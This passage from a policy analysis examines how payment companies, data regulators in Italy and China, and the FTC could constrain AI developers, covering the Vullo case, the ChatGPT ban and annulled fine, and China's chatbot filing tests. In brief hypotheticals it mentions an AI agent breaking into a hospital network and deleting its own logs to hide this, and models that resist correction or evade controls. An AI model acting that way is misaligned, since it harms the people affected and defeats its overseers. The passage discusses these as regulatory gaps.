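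They asked the six payment companies how each found and removed sellers of deepfake tools and content, and Payments Dive reports that they also wanted a commitment to further action. They wrote that payment companies "should be actively working to identify and remove any such sellers from their network", not just responding to complaints. Payment Expert (2025) reports that they also cited tools and sites that displayed card and wallet logos, and earlier cases in which payment companies had withdrawn from harmful content. The best-known example is from 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub over videos of sexual assault.

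The letter did not change any company's legal duties, so a company could have ignored the request without breaking the law. But if a state later sues a payment company for knowingly profiting from a deepfake seller, the letter may make it harder for the company to claim that it had never heard of the problem.

One signatory, South Carolina Attorney General Alan Wilson, described the letter in much stronger terms. In *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), he put the companies "on notice" to stop helping such sellers "or face potential legal consequences". A request and a threat from the same official can have very different legal consequences, and American courts had clarified the difference only a year earlier.

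### Operation Choke Point

Federal officials had put pressure on payment companies before. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that handled money for merchants it suspected of defrauding consumers, including some online payday lenders. The idea was reasonable, because a fraudster who takes money from people's accounts needs a bank to collect it, and a bank that ignores thousands of disputed payments is helping him.

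The operation became controversial because lawful merchants feared they were targets too. The FDIC had published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, which included both firearms dealers and Ponzi schemes. A cautious banker could easily read it as a list of customers to avoid. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department told Congress in August 2017 that the operation was over.

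Critics still cite Operation Choke Point, which President Trump's 2025 order on fair banking describes as a systematic effort to push banks away from lawful industries that regulators disliked. This one-sided account leaves out the fraud that prosecutors were investigating. Still, the FDIC's list of "high-risk" merchants shows how an official can influence payments without ordering anything. If a regulator published a similar list of AI developers, some banks would probably avoid doing business with them.

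### The *Vullo* case

The leading case on such pressure is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance administered by the broker Lockton and underwritten by Chubb and Lloyd's of London. One policy, Carry Guard, covered people who had intentionally shot someone, which New York law did not allow. The NRA also promoted the policy without the required licence. Vullo's department began investigating the insurance in October 2017.

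In February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 students and staff at a school in Parkland, Florida. Later that month, according to the NRA, Vullo met executives from Lloyd's and told them she wanted to weaken the NRA. She raised technical breaches across the New York market that had nothing to do with the NRA, and said her department would be "less interested in pursuing" them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, which Lloyd's agreed to do.

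That April, Vullo sent guidance letters encouraging the insurers and financial institutions she supervised to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA and to act promptly to manage them. In a press release the same day, she urged them to join companies that had already cut ties with the NRA. The three insurance companies later admitted breaches, paid fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million, and agreed not to offer NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

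The NRA sued Vullo, claiming that she had violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the claim was plausible. The Court had to assume that the NRA's account was true, because there had not yet been a trial. An official may criticise a group as forcefully as she likes and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing speech on her behalf. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action "in order to punish or suppress" the plaintiff's speech.

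The justices accepted four factors as a useful guide:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether she has regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company took her words as a threat;
- whether she mentioned bad consequences.

None of these is decisive alone. The justices also treated an offer of leniency like a threat, because promising to overlook violations if a company complies puts the same pressure on it as threatening to prosecute if it doesn't. The insurance was illegal, and Vullo could punish those breaches of insurance law, but not as a means of silencing the NRA.

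The justices relied partly on *Backpage v. Dart*, a 2015 case about card payments. A sheriff in Illinois had pressed the card companies to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site, to get rid of its adult section. The appeals court compared his method to killing someone by cutting off his oxygen supply instead of shooting him. It ruled against the sheriff even though he did not regulate card companies such as Visa.

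The NRA won on the point of law at the Supreme Court but later lost its claim against Vullo. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeal court, which could reconsider whether Vullo had qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. The Second Circuit decided in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) that she had immunity. It reasoned that in 2018 it was clear that an official could not coerce a company into suppressing speech, but not that this covered regulatory action against something other than speech, such as the sale of insurance. It ordered the lower court to dismiss the remaining claims. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

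An official who copied Vullo today would take a bigger risk than she did. The 2024 decision makes it much harder to claim that the law is unclear, and qualified immunity does not stop a court from ordering an official to withdraw a threat. The developer would still need money and patience to sue. The NRA sued in May 2018, and nearly eight years later it had no damages from Vullo.

### The fair banking order and reputation risk

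On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), an order against what he called "politicized or unlawful debanking". This means a bank or other financial company restricting someone's access to its services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because it dislikes their lawful business for political reasons. Trump gave banking regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their manuals and guidance. He also told them to look for institutions with policies that encouraged such debanking and, where the law allowed, to fine them.

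Vullo had based her guidance letters on reputation risk. The OCC and the FDIC define this as the risk that a bank's actions will damage its public image for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. Under their joint rule, FDIC (2026), which took effect on 9 June 2026, they may not criticise a bank over this risk or "require, instruct, or encourage" a bank to drop a customer because of it. Even negative feedback from an examiner counts as adverse action.

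The agencies argued that their examiners had no reliable way to predict public opinion. They also reviewed past written instructions to banks that mentioned reputation risk, and found that these did not help predict which banks would fail. Opponents of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, when customers lost confidence and withdrew their money. The agencies replied that those customers had doubted the banks' finances, which examiners may still consider. This is a good answer, but a limited one. Several critics also complained that the agencies had little evidence of regulators causing debanking in this way. The agencies answered, less convincingly, that the potential for misuse was reason enough for the rule.

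The rule still lets financial regulators ask about AI in some cases. It does not restrict their enforcement of sanctions or money-laundering law, and examiners may still raise cybersecurity and other operational risks, as long as these are not a pretext. An examiner could therefore ask whether an AI developer's software might expose a bank's payment system to attack, but could not tell the bank to drop the developer on the grounds that serving it would hurt the bank's reputation.

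The Federal Reserve stopped using reputation risk in its examinations in June 2025 and in February 2026 proposed a rule to codify that change, according to National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Proposes Rules to Codify Removal of “Reputation Risk”* (2026). Neither step binds state regulators, though the First Amendment binds state and federal regulators alike. One state regulator, New York's, also has powers over large AI developers under a separate statute.

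The joint rule does not tell banks whom to serve. But a bank that dropped an AI developer on its own initiative, because it disapproved of how the developer handled catastrophic risk, would have to consider how the White House might describe the decision. Bank lawyers now have to worry about the risk of dropping a controversial customer as well as the risk of keeping one, which was their concern ten years ago.

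### A request, a threat and a statute

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It has $3 billion from investors and earns $400 million a year, of which $40 million comes from $20 monthly subscriptions paid by card. The model took slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so no state law requires the company to publish a safety framework, and it has not published one. A state financial regulator who licenses payment processors wants them to drop the company until it does.

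A regulator who licenses payment processors could begin with a speech urging them to think carefully before serving developers that won't explain how they manage severe risks. This is probably lawful persuasion if she mentions no investigation or penalty. Processors will listen more closely because she can revoke their licences, but they may still ignore her. An examiner from the OCC or the FDIC has less freedom. The new rule forbids even encouragement when the argument is about a bank's image, so federal policy is stricter than the Constitution on this point.

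Suppose nobody acts on the speech. The regulator then invites a processor to a private meeting, mentions that the company has filed several reports late, and says she would be less interested in those reports if it dropped the developer. This closely resembles what the NRA said happened at Lloyd's, and a court would probably call it coercion.

The developer would still have to show that the official meant to punish or suppress speech. This is harder than it was for the NRA, because failing to write a safety framework is not obviously a political opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* to stress that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. In her view, a claim like the NRA's may fit better as a retaliation claim, in which the plaintiff must show that its speech was a reason for the official's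 action. The official can then respond that she would have done the same anyway.

The facts around the meeting would therefore matter. If the developer's chief executive had been campaigning against AI regulation, and two other developers without frameworks had kept their card accounts, the regulator would struggle to defend her actions. If she had treated all three alike and her notes covered only cyberattacks, she would have a reasonable defence. The developer could also argue that she was trying to force it to publish a safety framework, which raises a separate free speech question. Courts have given governments more leeway when they require businesses to disclose plain facts, but a safety framework also contains judgements about risk.

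Even if the First Amendment claim failed, the regulator would need some legal basis for the threat. The power to license payment processors and punish them for late reports does not include choosing their customers. The developer might well win on this simpler argument.

A statute would put a regulator in a much stronger position. Congress passed one for online gambling in 2006, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. Under the act and its regulations, payment companies must have procedures to identify and block payments for illegal gambling, and the law protects them from liability for blocking such payments. A legislature could do the same for AI. It could require every developer above a certain size to publish a safety framework, and require payment companies to stop serving any developer that a regulator found, after a hearing, had failed to publish one.

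The regulator could now tell a processor to comply or pay a fine. This is a threat in the ordinary sense, but she would be enforcing a general duty that legislators had approved. Under *Vullo*, she still could not use the statute only against developers whose opinions she disliked. The developer would certainly also challenge the statute itself.

Once a statute requires a framework, the state can fine the developer without involving payment companies. Congress involved them in gambling largely because many of the websites were abroad, where American officials could not easily reach them. The same reasoning applies to a deepfake seller with an overseas server and no known address, but not to an AI laboratory with an office in San Francisco.

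### Small sellers and large developers

Losing card payments is also a bigger penalty for some companies than for others. Civitai sold Buzz and memberships to individuals, so the loss threatened its main way of selling. The developer in the example would lose at most $40 million a year, a tenth of its revenue, and probably much less once its customers had switched to bank transfers. Leaving aside its other costs, its investors' money would cover the full loss for 75 years. Large businesses that buy AI services often pay by invoice, and cloud companies and investors don't fund laboratories by card. A developer that has not yet released a product may have no card payments to lose, even if it is training a highly dangerous model.

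Payment companies therefore have strong influence over small consumer businesses, including foreign ones, but little over frontier developers. They are also better able to judge whether the small businesses comply with a standard. A site that sells software for undressing people in photographs usually advertises what it does, so a processor's employee can check this in a few minutes. The employee could also check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but not whether it is any good, so a few pages of reassuring prose could be enough to pass. Nor could the employee reasonably be expected to judge whether the developer had really tested its model for help with biological weapons.

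Payment companies know how much a merchant sells, how often customers dispute payments and who owns the business. This information helps them find fraudsters and notice when a seller they have dropped returns under another name, but it reveals almost nothing about an AI model's capabilities. They could hire AI specialists, who would then have to overcome their employer's incentive to drop any merchant it has doubts about.

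Payment companies have more freedom to act than regulators. Their contracts let them drop a merchant over damage to the brand, with no hearing and often little explanation, while a public official needs a statute. *Vullo* restricts officials from using the companies' freedom to get around that requirement. Merchants also have reason to object. 404 Media described payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what content people can easily find online, and Civitai's users could not appeal to a court against the ban on images of real people, even if their images were harmless satire.

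Political support also depends on the target. Attorneys general from both parties signed the deepfake letter, and few politicians want to defend people who sell fake pornography of real people. Pressure on a lawful AI company over its safety policy would look to the present federal government like another Operation Choke Point. The most promising way to use payment companies seems to be a narrow statute against deepfake sellers. The statute could require payment companies to block only sellers that a court had found to be breaking the law. This would remove the guesswork about brand damage and give sellers a chance to defend themselves before being blocked.

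## Data regulators in Italy and China

A frontier developer would find it very hard to stop using personal data, though it could lose its card payments without much harm. It trains its models on text about millions of people, and millions more use its chatbots. A data protection authority therefore has grounds to act even if the developer has no financial customers. Italy's authority, the Garante, used its powers on ChatGPT four months after OpenAI launched it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates both personal data and online content, checks chatbots before the public can use them.

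### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' card numbers. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of this from the press and opened an investigation that soon went well beyond the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision in the case, lists the regulator's early concerns that OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data, seemed to have no legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about some of them, and had no filter to check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

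Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. That article lets an authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data. The order covered only people in Italy, but a chatbot cannot serve them without processing their data, so OpenAI closed the service there.

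On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions. It imposed them under Article 58(2)(d), which lets an authority tell a company to bring its processing into line with the law. OpenAI had to:

- explain to users and non-users how it trained models on their data, and show new users the explanation before they registered;
- let both groups object to this use of their data, and correct false statements about them or, if that was technically impossible, delete the data;
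- base its training on users' data on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", and no longer on its contract with them;
- ask all Italian users their age when the service returned, and submit a plan for proper age checks;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, all except the age-check plan and the campaign. The Garante let the service return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI had published a new privacy policy and an online form for Europeans to object to training on their data. As its legal basis, it chose legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh the company's reasons.

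Two of the changes were weaker than they looked. OpenAI could not reliably correct what the model wrote about a person, so it promised further research and offered an email address and the same form. The age check asked only for a date of birth, and a 12-year-old could enter a false one. In September 2023 OpenAI proposed a better check, in which an outside company, Yoti, would verify an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

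The Italian order is one of the clearest cases of an existing regulator changing a frontier developer's product. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the order led within weeks to concrete changes in a service used by hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI probably would not have made those changes voluntarily. The Garante did not need a new statute or a fine, because its order took effect immediately and OpenAI wanted to return to a large market. But most of the changes concerned notices, forms and access, and none required OpenAI to test what the model could do.

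### A €15 million fine and its annulment

The Garante adopted its final decision in November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had breached these parts of the GDPR:

| Breach | Articles | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it began training | 5(2) and 6 | €9 million for the first three together |
| Poor information for users and non-users | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | |
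| No system for checking ages | 24 and 25(1) | |
| Failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | 33 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | €5.68 million |

The Garante fined OpenAI almost 18 times as much over the campaign as over the leak. It considered the leak minor because only 440 Italian users were potentially affected and OpenAI had fixed the problem quickly and reported it, though to an authority without jurisdiction. It took the campaign more seriously because the campaign was a condition of ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview, advertisements in two papers and a web page without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

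OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation and had not expected to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with the GDPR before it starts to process personal data, whether or not its product succeeds. This seems right, and it matters for AI safety too, because a research preview can gain millions of users before its developer has decided whether it is a product.

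In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judge ruled only that the wrong authority had imposed the fine, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the fine was too high (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles people's data across several EU countries answers mainly to the authority where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. Italy's Garante began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and became the lead authority.

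The Garante thought it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. It sent Ireland only the question of false statements about people, because OpenAI was still working on the problem and any breach was continuing. The judge rejected this division. The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that opens an EU office in the middle of a case, so she turned to a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge answered that this wording did not limit the opinion to them.

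The judge called the opinion soft law, an authoritative guide to a regulation but not a primary source of EU law. The non-binding text was still decisive in court, much as approved guidance can be at a British money-laundering trial, but here the regulator lost because of it. An authority that relies on non-binding texts to extend its powers should expect companies to find other texts that limit those powers.

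*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on AI-Regulation.com, disputes the ruling. It argues that Ireland's authority comes from the Irish office, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the office existed. If so, nobody can punish the breaches from ChatGPT's launch, and a company could release a product first and open its European office when a fine looked close. The argument is strong about this result but weaker on the law, because the judge assumed that Ireland could take over the case and nobody has yet tested that in court. The analysis suggests that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

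The Garante declined to comment when the court announced the annulment, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*. It could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. Meanwhile, it continued to act against companies with no EU office. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes the Garante's decision of 3 July 2026 against Character Technologies, an American company whose chatbots play characters. The GDPR applied under Article 3(2) because the company had offered its service to Italians in Italian since April 2024. Its privacy notice stayed in English for more than a year after that, and was so vague that Italian users could have believed the company was already training on their conversations when it was not.

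### What personal-data law can do for AI safety

The Garante's concerns about age checks, accuracy and transparency are also AI safety concerns, though the last two overlap only in part. Age checks protect children from unsuitable answers, whether or not privacy is at stake. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but one that invents a safe dose for a medicine does not breach the GDPR. On transparency, the GDPR requires a company to explain what it does with people's data, while AI safety researchers want to know what the model can do and how the company tested it.

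The duty to report leaks under Article 33 also resembles the incident reporting that some AI laws require, but it applies only when personal data is involved. If an AI agent under test broke into a hospital's network and copied patient records, someone would have to report it. If the same agent deleted its own activity logs to hide what it had done, Article 33 would probably not apply.

Help with weapons shows the limit more clearly. A developer that removed all personal data from its training material would solve most of its problems under the GDPR, but its model could still explain how to make nerve gas, because the chemistry textbooks it learned from contain no personal data worth protecting. Better handling of personal data would not reduce this danger, because the danger does not come from how that data is processed.

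Article 35 requires a company to assess in advance any processing of personal data likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". OpenAI sent the Garante such an assessment in May 2023, with a first draft dated three months after ChatGPT's launch. A determined regulator could still argue that these assessments must cover chemical attacks, since an attack would certainly affect people's rights and freedoms. But a court would probably want some link between the personal data and the attack, and the textbook example has none.

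Loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's instructions and resists correction, is equally far from the law's purpose. The GDPR gives people some protection against decisions made solely by machines, such as an automatic refusal of credit, but this protection does not require anyone to check whether a model would evade its developer's controls.

The Garante, Italy's data regulator, can order a company to stop using data unlawfully, and such an order can take an entire service offline, including any dangerous features. American regulators have made companies delete models built with unlawfully used data. A data regulator could therefore stop a dangerous model that also breached privacy law, but it would have to let the model return once the developer had fixed the breach, even if the danger remained.

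### DeepSeek, Grok and the uneven European record

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in early 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the Italian ban, still in force in March 2026, to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI had cooperated, and its service was back in a month. DeepSeek has no EU office, so it has no lead authority, and *Establish, Then Escape?* counts a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel. Under the Roman judge's reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending national case by opening an EU office just before the first fine.

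In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It was the first time a lead authority had sought such an order over AI. X agreed to stop this use permanently, and the case ended in September. The Commission then opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts for training. Its annual report for 2025 still listed the inquiry as ongoing, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

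In a third Irish case, Meta paused its plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year after the Commission intervened in June 2024. During the pause, the Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the board adopted in December 2024. In this case soft law helped the regulator by giving the authorities a common position while the plan was still on hold. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on what the model could reveal.

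After several complaints about sexual and other deepfakes, the Garante looked at Grok again, as part of an investigation into services that generate realistic images or recordings from a real person's face or voice. It then issued a formal warning to users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, which makes fake nude images (Garante Privacy, 2026). It warned users because a person who uploads a colleague's photograph to such a tool is also processing personal data. The warning may deter some of them, but action against one user has less effect than action against the company that built the tool.

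Critics accuse European authorities of doing both too much and too little. OpenAI called the €15 million fine disproportionate. Cross-Border Data Forum also questioned its size, because Clearview AI, which built a mass facial-recognition database, had received a €20 million fine. The Garante calculated that OpenAI's fine was 1.58 per cent of its worldwide turnover in 2023. The GDPR allows up to 4 per cent for the most serious breaches, which would have been about €38 million. The fine was moderate by that measure, but the court never ruled on whether it was proportionate.

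The charge of uneven enforcement is harder to answer. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT in 2023, and a joint task force published preliminary views in May 2024. By March 2026 only the Garante had issued a final decision on the launch, and the Roman court had annulled the resulting fine, the only one in Europe for the launch. Users in Italy and Spain have the same rights under the same regulation, but the Garante issued an order within days while the Spanish authority had still not finished its investigation. The authorities' best reply is that they got OpenAI, Meta and X to change products through negotiation, without final decisions. But a negotiated change binds only the company that agrees to it, and other developers are left to guess what the law requires.

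### How China's filing system works

Chinese regulators step in before a service launches, whereas Italy's acted afterwards. The CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023, effective that August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. Officials apply this broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

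The measures do not explain what a company must do to pass. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained this in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document has no legal force of its own. In April 2025 the standards authorities issued a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The T marks the standard as recommended, so it is also formally voluntary.

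A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to launch a chatbot built on its own model first tests the model against TC260-003, or hires someone to do so. It then sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file, test the model themselves by asking it questions, and pass the application to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the chatbot to a public list and the start-up displays its filing number. Although the process is called "filing", the service cannot lawfully open to the public until the CAC accepts it.

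A start-up breaks no law by ignoring TC260-003, but the document has force because officials use it to judge applications. It tells applicants to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the results. A start-up could invent its own tests and argue that they were better, but few companies would try this, because they would be asking an official to take a personal risk by approving something unusual while their competitors submitted the expected figures.

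A developer that builds an app on a model already on the list follows a simpler procedure and registers the app with the local office. TC260-003 also tells companies that use someone else's model to choose one that has completed the filing. An unfiled model is therefore of little use to anyone who wants to serve the Chinese public, so the standard spreads through the supply chain. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

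### The tests and their numbers

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, infringement of individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. The company then has to meet these pass marks:

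| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
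| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last two tests penalise opposite errors, so a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. If the start-up's model refuses 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and 15 of the 300 permitted ones, it just passes both. An official can check this with simple arithmetic, but can't do the same for "robust" or "appropriate", the words used in the White House accord and the British principles.

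Precision does not make the pass marks suitable for every danger. Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and someone who wants help with a weapon rewords the same question 20 times. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A standard that allows one failure in 20 is plainly meant for offensive text, not catastrophes, even though real attempts are not independent and a partial answer may be useless. The company also writes its own question banks, subject to set minimums for each risk, so it may choose questions it knows its model handles well. Officials' own tests are the main check on this.

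TC260-003 tells companies to watch for catastrophic risks, including models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to pay particular attention to models that might help with malicious software or with biological or chemical weapons. This goes further than anything in the GDPR, but the document sets no question bank or pass mark for these risks, so a company can complete every numbered test without measuring any of them.

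### Censorship and the Chinese government's answer

The most serious criticism of the Chinese system is that its precise tests enforce political censorship. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism and obscenity. An accurate description of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would fall under several of these categories. Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, do not answer questions about the killings.

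To satisfy the CAC, a chatbot also has to give acceptable answers to some political questions. The questions a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a company can't comply simply by making its chatbot avoid politics.

The authorities defend the system as a balance between development and security, and they can point to concessions. A draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful, and retrain a model within three months to prevent forbidden output from recurring. The final measures called for efforts to improve the data's quality, dropped the three-month limit and exempted research. The cap on unnecessary refusals also helps ordinary users. These changes made the rules easier for companies to follow, but the objection to censorship remains because the same political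 subjects are still forbidden.

China's censorship rules also take up engineers' time that could go to safety work, such as testing whether a chatbot will help with nerve gas, because they have to stop it from insulting national heroes. The rules also make the filing procedure harder for other countries to adopt. The procedure would work with a different list of forbidden subjects, but a foreign government that wanted to adopt it would first have to convince its citizens that it did not intend to copy China's list.

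### The six questions for Italy and China

Italy's Garante has firm authority over personal data but almost none over other dangers. China's CAC has wider authority, since Chinese law allows it to act on nearly any content that threatens public order or national security. A court challenge claiming that a safety test falls outside the CAC's powers is unlikely to succeed in China, which makes the CAC's authority more secure but also more open to abuse.

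The GDPR applies directly to foreign developers that offer a service to Europeans, so the Garante did not need to work through an intermediary. The one-stop-shop rule then determines which authority can act against a developer, and the developer can influence this by choosing where and when to open an office. China's filing system applies to any company that wants to serve the Chinese public. It does not cover training or models used only inside the laboratory, where loss of control might first occur. It also does not stop people abroad from downloading models that Chinese companies have published.

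The GDPR's principles need interpretation, and the Garante and OpenAI disagreed about matters as basic as whether the company had identified a legal basis in time. The Chinese standard needs much less interpretation, at least for the risks it measures.

Both regulators can demand information. The Garante obtained OpenAI's account of its training sources, and the Chinese measures require companies to explain their training data and algorithms on request. The CAC receives test results before launch, while the Garante had to start its inquiry from newspaper reports. The Garante also has limited capacity for its workload. Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR* reports 130 inspections in 2025, against tens of thousands of complaints and reports.

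Procedural rules have weakened the Garante's penalties. Courts, beginning with Rome's, had also annulled some of its other fines for lateness, until Italy's highest court ruled in July 2026 that a 120-day limit applied to notifying a company of the charges and not to the final fine. Cyber Security 360 argues that a sanction is more credible if it survives such scrutiny. The Garante's temporary order was far more effective than its fine, because access to a market matters more to a developer than 1.58 per cent of its turnover. The CAC's main sanction also restricts market access, since a company that fails the CAC's review cannot launch its service, and one that misbehaves later may have to suspend it.

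The CAC has the full support of a government that regards control of information as essential to its survival. European data authorities are independent by law, which protects them from ministers but does not make them popular. Cross-Border Data Forum asks whether the wider fear of harming innovation has influenced them too. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon, though it largely upheld the findings that Amazon had breached the regulation.

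## Holding AI developers to their own promises: the FTC and the SEC

A data regulator can act only where a company handles personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, can act on false statements about almost anything that matters to a buyer, including the safety of an AI model. Neither agency can order a developer to pause training because a model looks dangerous. But both have decades of practice in punishing companies that mislead people, and they could act against a developer that misled customers or investors by promising to pause.

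### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, deception has three elements:

- the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the claim or omission was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did.

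The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material, though the company can offer evidence that customers did not care about them.

Ignoring the Seoul commitments is not itself illegal, but a developer breaks the law against false advertising if it advertises that it follows them when it has never set a risk threshold.

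The FTC applied this reasoning for years to a voluntary privacy code. From 2000, American companies could join an arrangement with the EU called Safe Harbor, which let them receive Europeans' personal data. To take part, a company had to certify to the US Commerce Department each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. Some companies let their certification lapse but kept claiming to be members. In January 2014 the FTC announced settlements with 12 of them. It did not have to show that any of them had mishandled personal data. It later brought similar cases under Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield.

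Those cases were easy to prove because the Commerce Department kept a public list of members. AI safety has no such list, and developers describe their compliance in looser terms. On a web page updated in July 2026, Anthropic explains how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. An investigator could check whether a company is meeting a commitment, but nearly any company that has made a start can truthfully say it is working towards one.

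The FTC has also acted on promises about future conduct. It sued Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information, for trying to sell its customer list when it failed in 2000. A developer's promise to pause training is also about future conduct, although it is much harder for an outsider to tell when the developer has broken it.

### What the FTC can order

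A first case under Section 5 usually ends in a settlement and an order that lasts 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. The order matters more than any payment because it makes the promise a legal duty, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

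The FTC's most striking AI remedy is making companies delete their models. The photo app Ever told users it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they chose it, but switched the feature on for most of them. It also kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. In 2021 the FTC made Ever's owner, Everalbum, delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had built with them. A year later the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. WW also paid $1.5 million under a separate children's privacy law.

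Deletion orders rest on the principle that a company should not keep what it made from data it had no right to use. This principle fits a chatbot trained on conversations that the developer had promised not to use. It fits a false safety promise much less well, because lying about testing does not make the training data improper to use. An order for regular outside assessments, which the FTC has imposed in privacy cases for years, would suit such a case better. The FTC would have to write the order precisely. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what that meant.

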